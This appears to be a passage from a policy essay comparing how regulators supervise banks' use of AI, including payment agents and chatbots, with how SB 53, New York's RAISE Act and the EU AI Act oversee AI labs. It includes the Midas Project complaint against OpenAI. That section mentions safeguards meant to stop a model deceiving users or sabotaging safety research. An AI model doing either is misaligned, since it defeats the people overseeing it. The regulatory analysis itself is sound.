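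The higher bar for MRAs matters more. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve them mainly for violations of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's financial condition. They issued a final rule on 27 August 2026. The OCC (2026) said in its announcement that it would issue an MRA over a bank's practices only when they met the rule's standard. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wants examiners to put material financial risks and substantive violations ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks". The OCC also proposed to separate technical violations of law from substantive ones and handle them without an MRA.

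The OCC went further for community banks and, from January 2026, dropped examination activities that no statute or regulation required (*OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*).

The OCC's November framework for AI is equally mild, and nothing in it is enforceable. The OCC says that a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of an agent's failure and that riskier uses "may" warrant more independent validation. It does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

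The request for information about banks' use of AI that the agencies promised in April does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Under these changes, the framework encourages examiners to ask about an agent's purpose, records and human oversight, but an examiner who finds a gap there may not have grounds for an MRA. The payments agent can lose at most $10,000 a day while its limits hold. At that rate, a bank with $10 billion in equity would take 27 years to lose 1% of it, or $100 million. An examiner could argue that the limits might fail, but would have no actual loss to point to.

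The mismatch is greater for the chatbot. If it gives ten customers a day advice that costs each of them $1,000, the customers lose about $3.7 million a year and the bank may lose nothing. The OCC could still act if the advice broke consumer law, and its proposed definition of a substantive violation takes account of the effect on customers. Harm that breaks no law would be harder for the OCC to act on.

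JPMorgan's London losses show how hard it is to apply a financial test in advance. They came to at least $6.2 billion, only about 3% of the bank's equity. In January 2012 an examiner would have seen a new model and some manual spreadsheets, which look like a process problem.

### The argument over the higher bar

In a letter to the White House, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, made a serious case that outdated supervision discouraged innovation and delayed AI tools for detecting fraud and defending against hackers. It said regulators should move from "cautious passivity to active encouragement" (*Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*). PYMNTS reported that the institute also wanted narrower guidance on models, because the existing guidance was poorly suited to AI with variable outputs.

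Supervisors don't bear the cost of the delay, and no examiner gets blamed for it. If a better fraud detector would save customers $2 million a month and waits six months for documents that nobody reads, customers lose $12 million.

Banks also object to the content of MRAs. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) describes examiners demanding that banks change a system's default settings or rework a governance framework even though the controls were working. It adds that examiners can in effect write rules this way, without the public consultation that rule-making requires. PwC sells advice to banks, but the complaint matches what the House witness said about Silicon Valley Bank.

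Some supervisors agree. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants a lighter touch for low-risk AI. Campbell reported that she has said she is working with regulators in other countries to emphasise innovation.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the regulators to scrap the higher bar. She warned that it could obstruct the oversight they need to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). In September 2026 a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance.

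The two sides disagree mainly about when an examiner should have to prove harm. Interest-rate risk is a material financial risk by any definition, so the new policy might have directed attention to it sooner at Silicon Valley Bank. But an examiner would have struggled to show likely material harm in 2021, when the bank was profitable and rates were near zero. By the time the harm was obvious, the bank was months from failure. A higher burden of proof does the most damage when problems develop quickly, as they do with AI.

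The ECB's method partly avoids this choice. Its investigators recorded and graded both minor and serious faults, so a bank with 29 findings knew which nine or so to fix first. American supervisors could have answered the complaint about trivial MRAs by ranking them more finely. Restricting MRAs instead makes it more likely that a small fault, such as an error in a spreadsheet formula, goes unrecorded until it is large.

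### What governments can see at AI labs

Governments have far less access to AI labs than to banks, though three recent laws have begun to change this.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law also protects staff who report catastrophic risks.

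SB 53 also covers models that a lab uses only internally. Large developers have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The lab's research agent should appear in these summaries if it could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The state has no examiner to compare the lab's summary with the underlying records.

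As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks chartered in New York. This is the closest any of these laws comes to treating a lab like a bank, but the office starts without the examination staff or long experience that the department has for banks.

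The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and notify it of serious incidents.

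Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them.

| | What officials can see | Internal use | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published frameworks, incident reports and summaries | Covered by the summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | Much the same, through a dedicated office | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
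| EU | Documents on request, and the model itself | Unclear if the lab never puts the model on the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal |
| US bank examiner | Almost any record | Covered | Orders, fines and limits on growth |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. The EU's powers are therefore the closest to a bank supervisor's. The Commission does not seem to have fined a developer yet, which is unsurprising because it has had these powers for only four months.

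The gap for internal use is a problem because a lab's most powerful model is often unreleased. The Act's preamble suggests that some purely internal uses fall outside the rules, but also that models posing systemic risk should always be covered once they are on the market. A lab could dispute which description fits a research agent that runs on an unreleased model. Bank examiners, by contrast, can review models that a bank uses only internally.

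None of these laws requires anyone to inspect how a deployer uses its own agents. At banks, that remains the job of federal and state examiners.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards this classification called for. Those safeguards were meant to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

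OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It did not think this model had that ability, though it had no definitive test and so relied on indirect ones. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. It also told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law.

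California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not say whether there was an investigation. No public ruling or penalty seems to have followed. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework, but the new text still leaves some doubt on this point.

OpenAI's reading may have been right, but people outside the company could do little to find out. The Midas Project had only published documents to work from. A bank examiner with the same suspicion could have asked for the emails and meeting notes from the week of the classification, to see whether staff had read the framework this way before the launch or only after the complaint. The attorney general could also seek such records, but through a legal investigation rather than as a matter of routine.

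The case also shows a weakness in laws that hold a company to its own promises. A lab can break the law by releasing a model without safeguard X if it wrote "we will apply safeguard X before release", but probably not if it wrote "we may consider safeguard X", so careful lawyers will prefer the second wording. The EU's code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain, but labs still set many of their own thresholds.

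### Harker and Hsu on supervising AI

Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, thinks examiners can use some of their existing tools on banks' AI without waiting for new rules.

Harker has a good point about access. An examiner who can read a bank's trading records can also read the payments agent's logs, and can ask who approved its limit without a definition of "agentic AI". But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all their usual tools, and the bank still failed. Since August, the OCC and the FDIC have made one of the most useful of those tools, the MRA, harder to use. His approach depends on examiners being willing and able to press a concern before a loss confirms it.

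Hsu thinks supervisors have to change their methods. In a July 2025 essay (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025), he argues that banks are growing faster than supervisory teams, that technology changes too quickly for annual plans, and that critics leave supervisors little room for error. He wants supervision to become ten times better and proposes three changes.

He would first replace the yearly plan, which mostly carries over last year's priorities, with continuous decisions about where to look. Teams would mix specialists with people who can move between subjects. They would share clear priorities but have more freedom to act, because the committees that supervisors set up after 2008 made supervision consistent but slow.

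His other proposal resembles a tiering scheme for the supervisor's work. Software would check routine matters such as documentation, and people would continuously follow a bank's risk reports and internal audits. Full examinations would go to the highest risks, such as banks whose results differ sharply from their competitors'. An examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, so using fewer of them for small matters would free a lot of time.

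Much of this is sensible, and continuous priorities might have helped the team that inherited Silicon Valley Bank's old rating. But Hsu gives no evidence that a tenfold improvement is possible and says little about getting supervisors to act on what they find, which was the larger problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

Automated monitoring also depends on the figures the bank reports. Software that compared the bank's reported interest-rate risk with its limit would have raised an alarm as early as 2017. The same software could have recorded the problem as solved in April 2022, when the bank changed its assumptions about deposits. A supervisor would do better to have the software flag every changed assumption that ends a breach, and to send an examiner to ask why the bank changed it.
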